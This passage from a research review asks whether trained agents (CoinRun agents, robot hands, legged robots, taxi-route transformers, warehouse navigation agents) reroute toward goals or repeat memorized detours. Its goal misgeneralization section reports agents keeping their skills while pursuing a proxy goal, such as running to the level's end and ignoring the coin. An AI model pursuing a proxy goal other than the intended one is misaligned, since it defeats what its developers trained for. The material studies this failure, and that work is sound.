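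The agents probably scored zero because they had learned very little, not because they had memorized the generator's patterns. An impossible level never yields a reward, so agents can't learn from it what works. Some of the hand-made puzzles were also larger than any training level. But the generator did produce useful levels. Methods that drew on the same random levels, but replayed the most promising ones more often, solved up to 36% of the puzzles. An estimate of training coverage therefore depends not only on the generator's code but also on which levels the training program selected, how often it replayed them, and how many the agent could solve.

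### When the skill carries over and the goal does not

All these tests measured whether the agent could reach a goal whose position was clear. CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, also raises the question of what the agent is trying to reach. The agent starts at the left end of a level, must get past pits, lava and monsters, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

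Training on more levels of the same kind does not help. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

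A better control removes only the coin and keeps the agent's skills. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) trained an agent on levels drawn from a pool of about 100 million. The agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was made invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than a policy for which the coin was invisible, so the coin may have had some weak influence, but it clearly did not guide most of the agent's movements.

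The 100 million levels varied widely in their pits and platforms, but the coin was always at the end of the level. In the replication, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin.

That share is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which a wrong goal and the right one usually called for the same behaviour. In one game, agents learned the right goal when the two goals called for different behaviour on about 1% of levels, but the other two games required about 10%. The researchers also proved a theorem that helps explain why rare levels can have so little effect. If the best possible score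 on each level is at most 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal on every level falls short of the best average score by at most α, where α is the share of levels that distinguish the goals. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best average score, the wrong-goal agent can count as fully trained when α is no larger than ε.

The coverage calculation therefore can't establish that the agent learned to handle a case. With 500 levels, a case that occurs in 2% of levels was almost certainly in training, but ignoring it lowers the average score by at most 0.02, so the agent may have encountered it hundreds of times without changing its policy. Training that seeks out levels with large shortfalls can counter this. In one of the three games, agents trained this way learned the right goal when only 1% of levels in the underlying supply were separating levels, whereas ordinary sampling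 needed about 10%.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what their CoinRun agent was pursuing instead of the coin. It could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so they made that wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. But the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

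In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and its training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' grids similarly picked up a useless key, but in the chest game the researchers had set the training conditions themselves, so they could say where the habit came from.

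Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell a misdirected agent from one that just repeats movements. They compare a trajectory's probability under policies that pursue some goal with its probability under policies that pursue none. In a small grid, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that always went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorized a path and moved at random when started elsewhere. But the method uses only behaviour, so a complete lookup table, like Shah's for tic-tac-toe, would get the same score as a planner.

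If an experimenter had left the coin at the far right of a CoinRun level and put a new pit in front of it, the agent would probably have jumped the pit, touched the coin and passed the blocked-path test. An agent that wanted the coin would do this, but so would an agent heading for the wall, or a policy with no destination that only moves right and jumps over obstacles. The last of these best fits the run through the permeable wall. A harder pit would test only how well the agent jumps, so to tell the three apart, the experimenter has to move the coin, the wall and the end of the level away from one another.

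## Domain randomization and adaptation within an episode

A robot can run into trouble even when nothing blocks its path, because its fingers slip or a motor fails. Developers often prepare robots for such problems with domain randomization, which means randomly varying physical or visual properties of a simulator during training. As with generated levels, training may then already include a disturbance that an experimenter later takes to be new.

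The training objective is the average return over all the simulator settings that the agent might get:

J(θ) = E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} E_{τ ~ p(τ | θ, ξ)} [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T ]

Here θ is the weights of the policy network, and ξ is one set of simulator settings, such as the masses, friction coefficients and time delays that *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) gives as examples. The developer chooses p(ξ), the distribution from which the training program draws the settings. E is an average, first over the settings and then over the trajectories τ that the policy produces under them. The reward at step t is r_t, the discount factor is γ, and T is the last step. The goal of training is to find the weights θ that maximize J.

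### One behaviour for every setting, or a switch between behaviours

Suppose a robot hand has to lift an object that is rough in half of the episodes and slippery in the other half, and the hand cannot see which it is. A light grip gets a reward of 1 on the rough object and 0 on the slippery one, because the hand drops it. A firm grip is slower and gets 0.6 on either. A policy without memory should always use the firm grip, since the light grip averages only 0.5. This policy collects a total reward of 6 over an episode of ten lifts, ignoring the discount.

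A policy with memory can start with the light grip and switch to the firm one if the object slips. It collects 10 on the rough object and 0 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 on the slippery one, averaging 7.7. Training therefore favours a policy that infers the setting from recent events. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) use a general theory to reach a similar conclusion, that memory is important when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) adds that a policy without access to ξ has limited ability to adapt to different physics.

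In half of all episodes, training rewarded the hand for failing once and then reaching the same end by another means, so seeing this switch would not by itself show goal-directed rerouting. Freezing the network's weights rules out relearning in the maze agents described earlier, but it would not help here because this policy adapts through its memory while its weights stay the same.

When a robot recovers, we should ask whether it had already stored the successful behaviour as a response to this kind of trouble, selected it by trying out stored behaviours, or constructed it after the trouble began.

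### The robot hand that solved Rubik's Cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a neural network entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary solver software computed which faces of the cube to turn. The network received one subgoal at a time, either to rotate the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the cube to bring a different face to the top. Any goal pursuit in the network therefore concerned handling the cube, not solving the puzzle.

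Training began in a single simulated world that the researchers had calibrated to the real robot. Each randomized property had a lower and an upper limit, which were equal at first. From time to time the training program set one property to one of its limits, drew the others from their current ranges, and counted how many subgoals the policy achieved in the episode, up to 50. Once the program had 240 results for a limit, it averaged them. It widened the range by a small step if the average was at least 20 and narrowed it if the average was 10 or less. By the end of training, after about 13,000 years of simulated experience, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s² and the mass of the cube between 36 and 158 grams.

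On the real hand, the best policy averaged 26.8 subgoals over ten trials. In two of them, it completed all 43 subgoals of a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube. Of two other policies trained for two weeks each with less computing power, the one with automatically widened ranges averaged 3.8 subgoals and the one with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8.

An unplanned change also showed how fragile hand-chosen ranges can be. An older policy for turning a plain block once averaged 18.8 successes in a row on the real hand. When the researchers ran it again, it averaged 4.0, presumably because they had modified the equipment since.

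To test whether the cube policy adapted during an episode, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips and tried three kinds of interference after the tenth and thirtieth flips. Without interference, the first flip took longest, and the policy eventually settled at about 4 seconds per flip, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than at the start.

- **Resetting the memory.** The physics stayed the same, but the next flip took markedly longer, and the policy then sped up again. It hardly ever dropped the cube, which already lay well in the hand.
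- **Drawing new physical settings.** The policy slowed down in the same way but failed more often than after a memory reset, probably because it was still acting on what it had inferred about the old settings.
- **Disabling a random joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The policy never quite did as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the beginning, and even in those trials it never matched its performance with an intact hand.

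The memory reset is the most informative of the three, since it would not have affected a policy that relied on a single behaviour that tolerated variation. Something in the memory was evidently making the flips faster. The researchers also trained a small separate network to predict, from the contents of the memory alone, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of an episode and over 80% within ten seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces.

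The broken joint is closer to a blocked path. The researchers offer two explanations for the lasting gap between a joint that broke midway and one broken from the start. The memory may have become harder to change after ten flips with a healthy hand, or the policy may have had less time to learn about the fault. The policy adapted to the fault, but the result does not show whether it worked out a new way to hold the cube or reused one it had practised with other unreliable hands.

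### Disturbances that resemble trained ones

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the real hand while it was working. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several flips and rotations under each condition, though the researchers did not count its successes. OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, describes the giraffe as one of the situations the system "never saw during training".

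The simulator contained no giraffe, but a policy responds only to a disturbance's effects on its sensors and joints. Let P_ξ(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the simulator with settings ξ moves from situation s to s′ after action a, and let P_d(s′ | s, a) be the same probability for the real hand under disturbance d. If the two are equal in every situation the hand gets into, and the sensors work alike, the policy will act on the disturbed hand as it did in that simulation. If they are only roughly equal, its behaviour will often be similar.

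The glove changes the friction between the fingertip and the cube. A fingertip that presses on the cube with force N can resist a sideways pull of up to μN before it slips, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ were 0.8 for the bare fingertip and 1.2 for the glove, and training covered values from 0.5 to 1.5, the glove's friction would fall within the training distribution. The table lists the closest match in the simulator for each disturbance.

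| Disturbance of the real hand | Closest variation in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Rubber glove | Friction, and the size and position of the hand's parts |
| Fingers strapped together | Range of the joints, and random interference with their commands |
| Pokes with a pen or giraffe | Random forces and torques on the pieces of the cube |
| Blanket | Noise in the observations |

Some of these matches are better than others. A poke is a force on the cube, and the simulator applied such forces constantly. Narrowing the joint ranges is a poorer imitation of straps, because it limits each finger separately, while straps make one finger's movement depend on another's. Adding a little noise to the cube's position is also different from hiding the cube from the cameras, as a blanket can. The straps and the blanket are therefore better candidates for structural novelty than the giraffe's poke, but without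 success counts they are weak evidence.

Even the disabled joint has a counterpart in training. To prepare the policy for faults that nobody had modelled, the researchers mixed its commands with those of a second network, whose weights they drew at random for each episode:

executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × random network's action

The training program could set α separately for each joint. At α = 1, the policy has no control over a joint. That joint still moves, unlike the disabled joint, but in both cases the policy has to rely on the remaining joints. How closely training matched the test depends on how large α became.

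Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for each of so many training environments and has to learn a procedure for adapting instead. This is plausible, but a policy does not need a separate solution for each environment. In the lifting example, two grips and one rule for switching between them are enough for any number of rough and slippery objects. The hand's recoveries may well consist mostly of stored responses of this broader kind, but a network contains no list of its responses that anyone could check to confirm this.

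### A walking robot that searched a store of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built a six-legged robot whose alternative gaits can be listed. Before any damage, a program searched in simulation for fast gaits and sorted them by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. Each of the six legs had five possible shares, and the program kept only the fastest gait it found for each of the 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. After two weeks and 40 million candidates, it had a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

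When the damaged robot noticed that it had slowed down, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured the result, and corrected the predictions for similar gaits. After one test, and leaving aside measurement noise, the correction is

new prediction = old prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed)

where k runs from 1 for the tested gait itself down towards 0 for very different gaits. Suppose the robot expected 0.30 m/s from a gait and measured 0.05. A similar gait with k = 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28 falls to 0.08, while a very different one with k = 0.1 and a prediction of 0.25 falls only to 0.225. The robot will therefore try the different one next. (The full method also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is still uncertain.) It stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

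Cully and colleagues tested the robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. This damage cut the speed of a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 m/s to between 0.03 and 0.05 m/s. The gaits the robot found reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 m/s, after a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. The same method worked on a robot arm with 14 different joint faults, usually in less than 30 seconds.

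The robot found these recoveries by trying out gaits from a stored map. After it lost its middle left leg, some of the gaits that were still fast had hardly used that leg before. An experimenter can look up the chosen gait in the map and confirm that it existed before the injury and that nobody had included the injury when making the map.

Choosing a stored alternative can be goal-directed rerouting rather than a memorized detour. The program had not learned any of its gaits as a response to a missing leg, and the robot adopted one only after measuring that it worked on the damaged body. This fits the definition, although the engineers had written the goal, walking speed, into the program. The store also limits what the robot can find, because the program kept only the fastest gait of each type for the intact robot. A gait that is slow on six legs but fast on five may be missing from the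 map.

Other robots construct their recoveries. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) presents a method that uses equations for the damaged robot's motion to search for a suitable gait. It restores walking in under an hour, without prior training or a map of gaits. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a soft robot with a new body and a new motor failure has no stored repertoire and only nine trials to recover. The researchers generated a second test group of 75 bodies from new random seeds, checked that none overlapped with earlier groups, and sealed the group before evaluating any outcome. They also scored each body by its worse result across two damage patterns, so that success on an easier pattern could not hide failure on a harder one.

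*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) points out that a gait may look good in a brief test but deteriorate when the robot keeps using it. Its method searches for a gait without returning the robot to its starting position between attempts. On 108 held-out tasks with a simulated six-legged robot, the method improved the final gait after amputations, fractures and locked joints.

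### Trained networks and faults absent from training

Many recent policies are trained on the faults they will face. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, trained a robot hand with 16 joints on six types of fault, including locked joints, restricted joints and delayed commands. The training program varied the affected joint, the severity and when the fault began, and it selected the fault types with the lowest recent success more often. A locked finger joint is therefore a familiar obstacle for this hand, but training included none of the 4,320 possible combinations of simultaneous faults in two joints (120 pairs of joints, with 36 ways to assign fault types to each pair).

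Leaving one fault off such a list would not necessarily make it new. In one of Deng and colleagues' fault types, a joint carries out only a fraction g of each commanded change:

delivered target = previous target + g × (commanded target − previous target)

As g approaches 0, the delivered target stops changing and the joint is practically locked. A hand trained on severe cases of this fault would have practised with a nearly locked joint, even if the word "locking" appeared nowhere in its training program.

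*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) tested a policy under conditions further from its training. The policy learned to imitate several experts, each of which controlled a modular robot with a particular kind of damage. The tests then cut off modules in ways that had not occurred in training. These tests have instance novelty, but the general pattern of losing a part and moving with the rest was familiar.

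Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, tested something closer to structural novelty. They trained a walking policy on about 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels, and gave it a memory reaching back many seconds. They then tested it in simulation on ten robot models it had not trained on. The policy averaged 0.96, where 1 means reaching the goal, compared with 0.78 for a policy that received exact measurements of each body but had a much shorter memory.

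Liu and colleagues tested real robots with damage that they had not included in training. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs, and was walking after 2 to 3 seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds before it began to swing its thighs widely and move forward. These are demonstrations without success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the policy recovers.

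The origin of these recoveries is also uncertain. A rolling robot began walking when the researchers locked its wheels and went back to rolling when they unlocked them. Training had included four-legged robots without wheels, so the policy had probably already learned a walking gait. A locked knee resembles a joint with very narrow limits, and the researchers had varied joint limits widely. But they had generated no three-legged robots, so balancing on three legs is harder to trace to training, and walking on the stumps is harder still. During the seconds of stepping in place, the policy may have been constructing a new gait or identifying its changed body before using a stored response, and the two would look the same.

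*DexFormer 2.0* (2026) describes a policy for controlling robot arms and hands, trained on 18 arm-hand combinations without injected faults. When the researchers held one hand joint still in simulation, the policy's success rate at grasping and holding an object fell from 89.01% to 81.74%. This is a small loss for a fault absent from training, but a grasp can often succeed without one particular joint. If the policy's usual grasp hardly used that joint, the policy had no need to reroute.

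The experiments on new arm-hand pairs are more revealing because they vary training coverage directly. Every version of the policy trained with all four arms and six hands, and only the number of pairs changed. With equal total practice, success on the same six unfamiliar pairs was 0.07% after training on 6 pairs, 5.65% after 12 and 51.18% after 18. Removing the memory from the 18-pair version cut its success from 51.18% to 24.45% on the unfamiliar pairs, but only from 89.01% to 79.14% on familiar ones. Both wide coverage and memory therefore helped the policy with new pairs of familiar arms and hands.

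## Models whose past routes are known: the Manhattan taxi experiment and its reanalysis

Researchers who train a robot in simulation know the simulator's settings but rarely record everything the robot did there. A model that learns only from written routes is easier to check, because its training file lists them all. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) made such files from a map of Manhattan and taxi ride records, trained models on them, and then forced the models off course.

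### Three kinds of route

The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. The researchers wrote each route as a line of text with the start, the destination, one of eight compass directions for every move, and an end marker. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next item in the line, with no reward for reaching the destination. They trained a separate model on each of three training files.

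- **Shortest paths.** For the pickup and dropoff points of real rides, a program computed the shortest route. This gave 2.9 million routes.
- **Noisy shortest paths.** The researchers lengthened streets at random, as traffic might, and recomputed the shortest routes. They did this 50 times, which gave 31 million routes.
- **Random walks.** A program started at a random intersection and took random turns, up to a length of about 100. The place where it stopped counted as the destination. This gave 91 million routes.

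The researchers then gave each model start and destination pairs that were not in its training file. Between 96% and 99% of the routes followed real streets to the destination, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. The models were therefore not reproducing stored routes, although a new route can share long stretches with old ones.

### A single forced turn

At each step of the detour test, the researchers replaced the model's move with another legal move with a fixed probability. Random detours used any legal move, and adversarial detours used the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The model had to continue from its new position, and a route to the destination within 100 moves always remained. A forced turn leaves the preferred street open, unlike a closed door, and it looks the same in the text as the model's own moves.

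The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | Kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
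| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

Even in the 1% column, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell by 30 to 33 percentage points. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, so at this rate about 1 − 0.99³⁸ = 32% of rides would contain a forced turn. The two figures are close, which suggests that nearly every ride with a forced turn ended in an invalid route.

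The training file may explain this. A shortest path never contains a wrong turn, so it never contains a correction either. After a forced turn, the model has to continue a route that began inefficiently for its start and destination, and no such route occurred in training. The file may well include a ride from the new intersection to the same destination, but that ride would begin at the intersection, with no wrong turn before it. The noisy file has ten times as many routes, but each is still efficient under some pattern of traffic.

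Random walks often turn away from the destination, so forced turns are ordinary for the model trained on them. Its 99% score at the lowest detour rate is what we would expect from wide training coverage. The test has instance novelty for this model because the exact rides are new, but its training data included many routes that wandered off and still ended at the stated destination. Neither model size nor the amount of training explains its advantage over the noisy-path model. Both networks had 1.5 billion weights, and the noisy-path model processed more text, about 8.4 billion items compared with 4.7 billion.

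Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. When they replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, a model trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, while a model trained on synthetic games completed 97%.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) later used the same shortest-path file but trained models to predict up to eight moves ahead instead of one. With forced turns at a rate of 1%, 69.2% of routes were valid after ordinary training. The best alternative, which also tied the model's internal predictions to the states along the real route, raised this to 73.3%. Changing the prediction task therefore did little to make up for the narrow choice of training routes.

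In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random-walk data for six passes, whereas the original model was trained for one. With random detours at 75%, ordinary training produced 85% valid routes, and two other training objectives produced 95%. They had noticed that performance was still improving after one pass, so the original model's 74% was probably due in part to short training. Their network was also smaller than the original, so the comparison is not exact.

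### Testing for a street map

Vafa and colleagues blamed the failures on incoherent internal maps. They argued that legal moves alone are not enough evidence of a good map, using the example of a Connect Four game with 1,000 rows that continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

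They therefore devised two stricter tests. The compression test uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same moves are legal after either route, so a model with a good map should allow the same continuations after both. A pair fails if the model gives any move in 30 continuations sampled after the first route a probability below 1% after the second. The distinction test uses routes that end in different situations and checks whether the model identifies which continuations are legal in only one of them.

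The shortest-path model passed the compression test for 10% of the situations sampled, the noisy-path model for 5% and the random-walk model for 50%. In the distinction test, the shortest-path model identified 20% of the continuations that should have separated two situations, the noisy-path model 24% and the random-walk model nearly all.

The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied, adding a street wherever a route needed one that did not exist. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, which is good evidence that the model's errors had a pattern. An incoherent map inside the model is only one possible source of such a pattern.

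### A faithful map and a compass

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside the random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. They averaged the activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which left a characteristic pattern for each one. They could then identify the taxi's position by comparing the current activity with these patterns, with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They could also read from the activity where each legal move would lead, with 89.2% accuracy.

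To check whether the model used the patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with that of another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the move that would have reached the destination from the substitute position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit.

The activity also contained a signal for the direction from the taxi to its destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they set this signal to a chosen direction, the taxi travelled that way with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, about 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the model reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%. Removing an equally large random part of the activity made no difference. The model thus relied on different mechanisms to stay on the streets and to reach the destination, and a test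 that counted only legal moves would not have detected the loss of the compass.

The random-walk model's detours are more than a list of stored corrections because the model has a compass. After a forced turn, the compass gives the direction of the destination from the new position, and the model favours legal moves in that direction. Following the compass alone could still take a taxi into a dead end that happens to point the right way. None of the mechanisms the researchers describe compares whole routes, although other researchers have found planning inside some networks. The model's choices depend on where the taxi and its destination are now, so they are closer to goal-directed rerouting than a memorized detour is, but they don't show that the model works out a complete alternative route.

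Its successful routes were also indirect, averaging 3.7 times the length of the shortest ones for destinations 10 to 25 moves away, even without forced turns. The detour test accepts any arrival within the limit, so some of the successes may come from wandering with a slight preference for the right direction. Beckmann and colleagues found another signal that controlled the wandering. Turning this signal down shortened the routes to 1.26 times the minimum, and 88.6% of rides still ended at the destination.

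### Why the map failed in use

The patterns for about 4,500 intersections share a small part of the network's activity, so they overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, another intersection's pattern can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns.

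Serious slips were concentrated in positions where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up only 0.1% of those in rides like the ones used for training, compared with 5.4% in what the researchers call the stress test, a rerun of the rides behind the reconstructed map. These positions accounted for 57.4% of the rides that left the street grid. The two points in each test pair were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

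The detour test created similar conditions. A single forced turn disturbed the position signal no more than a turn the model had chosen, but repeated adversarial turns kept the taxi far from its destination until late in the ride. Positions with at least 40 moves made and 20 to go made up 32.3% of positions in the detour test, but only 0.4% in ordinary rides. The positions where the test was hardest were therefore rare even in the random-walk file, with its 91 million routes.

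In 10,000 rides with adversarial detours at a rate of 75%, the model stopped at the destination in 63.6%, made an illegal move in 25.6% and stopped somewhere else in 10.7%. The original 51% had a standard error of 5 points. In a separate run, strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised success from 63.1% to 71.9%, removing about a quarter of the failures. Poor localization therefore caused some of the failures, but most remain unexplained, perhaps because the intervention was imperfect.

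The failures on the compression test arose in the continuations, after the shared intersection, so the test did not measure what it was intended to. In all 146 pairs of routes, the model's activity correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The model is fragile, as the original experiment found, but it was wrong to infer from the model's routes that its map was incoherent.

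### What the shortest-path models were missing

The faithful map belongs to the random-walk model only. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the other two, with these results.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections with the full set of legal moves represented | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
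| Error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with adversarial detours at 75% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The models whose performance collapsed after a forced turn had a working compass, only somewhat less accurate than the random-walk model's, but they lacked a reliable representation of where the taxi was and which moves were possible there. They probably had little need for one in training. On an efficient route, the start, the destination and the moves so far leave few plausible next turns, so a model can predict well without representing every exit of every intersection.

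The low figures for intersections depend partly on the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained classifier identified the position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for matching the activity to average patterns. The original experiment had also used a classifier, with 91% accuracy. The activity therefore contained information about position in some form. But when the researchers edited the activity along the directions the classifier used, the model chose the right move in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% when they used the average patterns. Much of the information a classifier can read may have little effect on the model's choices.

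### Demonstrations of an aisle that is now blocked

The taxi models were trained from scratch, but many current agents build on a large model already trained on data that outsiders cannot inspect. An experimenter can still control which routes such an agent receives as examples. *MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated warehouse. Its agent used Intern-S2-Preview-397B, a model that takes images and text, with frozen weights. The agent had to find items without a map in 100 navigation tasks.

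For each task, the researchers supplied four near-optimal demonstrations from different starting positions. They started the agent from a new position and blocked a passage that lay on both the best route from there and at least one demonstrated route. Another route always remained open. If the agent tried to enter the blocked passage, it stayed where it was, received feedback and lost a step.

The agent received the demonstrations in one of several forms. "Full-context" memory contained the recorded actions with selected images. "Episodic" memory retrieved the demonstrated view most similar to the current one and returned the next few actions. "Summary" memory was a written description of objects, landmarks and routes, and "semantic" memory contained general advice about navigation. The baseline, "working" memory, held only the last six steps of the current attempt. The other versions of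 the agent also had those six steps.

The follow rate in the table is the share of attempts in which the agent tried at least once to enter the blocked passage. The recovery rate is the share of those attempts that still succeeded. Retained success is the blocked-route success rate divided by the open-route rate.

| Memory | Success, open route | Success, blocked route | Retained success | Follow rate | Recovery rate |
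|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 22.3% | 10.0% | 45% | 64.7% | 11.8% |
| Full-context | 48.0% | 28.0% | 58% | 71.0% | 30.5% |
| Summary | 44.0% | 17.3% | 39% | 80.3% | 15.3% |
| Semantic | 17.0% | 4.3% | 25% | 59.0% | 6.3% |
| Episodic | 66.0% | 37.0% | 56% | 63.3% | 29.6% |

Even the agent without demonstrations tried the blocked passage in 64.7% of attempts, presumably because it lay on a natural way to the target. Only the part of the follow rate above this baseline can come from copying the outdated route in the demonstrations. This excess is about 16 points for the written summary and absent for episodic memory.

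The agent with episodic memory had the highest success on blocked routes, but its recovery rate was close to 30%, as it was with full-context memory. Multiplying the follow rate by the recovery rate shows that recoveries made up only about half of the successes with episodic memory, compared with over three quarters with full-context memory. In the remaining successes, the agent never tried to enter the blocked passage. Comparing only overall success would therefore suggest that episodic memory made the agent better at rerouting, which the recovery rates do not support.

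Even when an agent recovered, it may have copied the detour from one of the four demonstrations, which started in different places and may have included the way round. General advice helped little. The agent with semantic memory, which included suggestions such as choosing detours, recovered in only 6.3% of cases, but it also did poorly when the route was open.

Tang and colleagues controlled which warehouse routes the agent received, but what the model had learned in pretraining is unknown. Their experiment can therefore show how an agent uses a known demonstration after it becomes outdated, but not that a successful detour was new to the model.

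### Detour rules in readable text

A detour can be stored outside a model's weights. In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the model frozen and changed the harness, the software around it that contains its instructions, manages its memory and tools, and checks its output. In each of ten rounds, an AI optimizer read records of the agent's attempts, looked for recurring mistakes and rewrote parts of the harness. The optimizer built on a new version only if the agent succeeded more often with it on the tasks used for optimization.

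The initial harness gave little guidance on blocked movements, and the agent often stayed stuck at the same obstacle. An early rewrite added the rule "do not repeat the blocked action". A later version told the agent to rotate after several blocked directions. Eventually the response depended on which direction was blocked, where the target lay and how far the agent had to go to clear the obstacle. The optimizer also wrote code that recorded the name of the blocked action and added a warning to the next prompt.

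After these changes, the share of valid actions immediately after a blocked move rose from about 44% to 68%. The rules may not explain the whole increase, because the agent also consulted a depth-estimation tool after nearly 100% of blocked moves, up from about 70%.

One rule, which had the agent move sideways before going forward after a blocked or repeated approach, behaved just like a memorized detour. It helped on basic navigation tasks, but on a longer task it triggered repeatedly and sent the agent into nearby obstacles. The optimizer later restricted obstacle avoidance to cases with evidence of a blockage. Because the rule is readable, no one has to infer the habit from many runs, and an experimenter could delete the rule and repeat the test.

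Success on navigation tasks outside the optimization set rose from 66.0% to 75.3% with the larger of two models. This overstates the likely benefit, because Lee and colleagues report the best score of any round on those tasks, and in several runs later versions did no better or got worse on them. The rules had begun to fit the tasks they came from. Reading the harness also can't fully explain a detour, because the frozen model still interprets the rules and may have learned others in pretraining.

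### How to read a failed detour

If an agent fails after a detour, its earlier success depended on something the detour took away. The training file makes it fairly clear that the shortest-path taxi model depended on being on an efficient route, since it had been trained only to continue such routes. Its failure is strong evidence that its competence was narrow. The failure does not show that the model was repeating memorized routes, because it had found the shortest route between nearly all the unfamiliar pairs of points in the test. It also does not show that the model lacked a signal for its destination.

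An agent's failure rate without the obstacle also matters, because an agent that rarely reaches its target provides little evidence about detours. In the warehouse, the agent with only working memory failed 78% of the open tasks and 90% of the blocked ones, so its failures on the blocked tasks are weak evidence that it cannot reroute.

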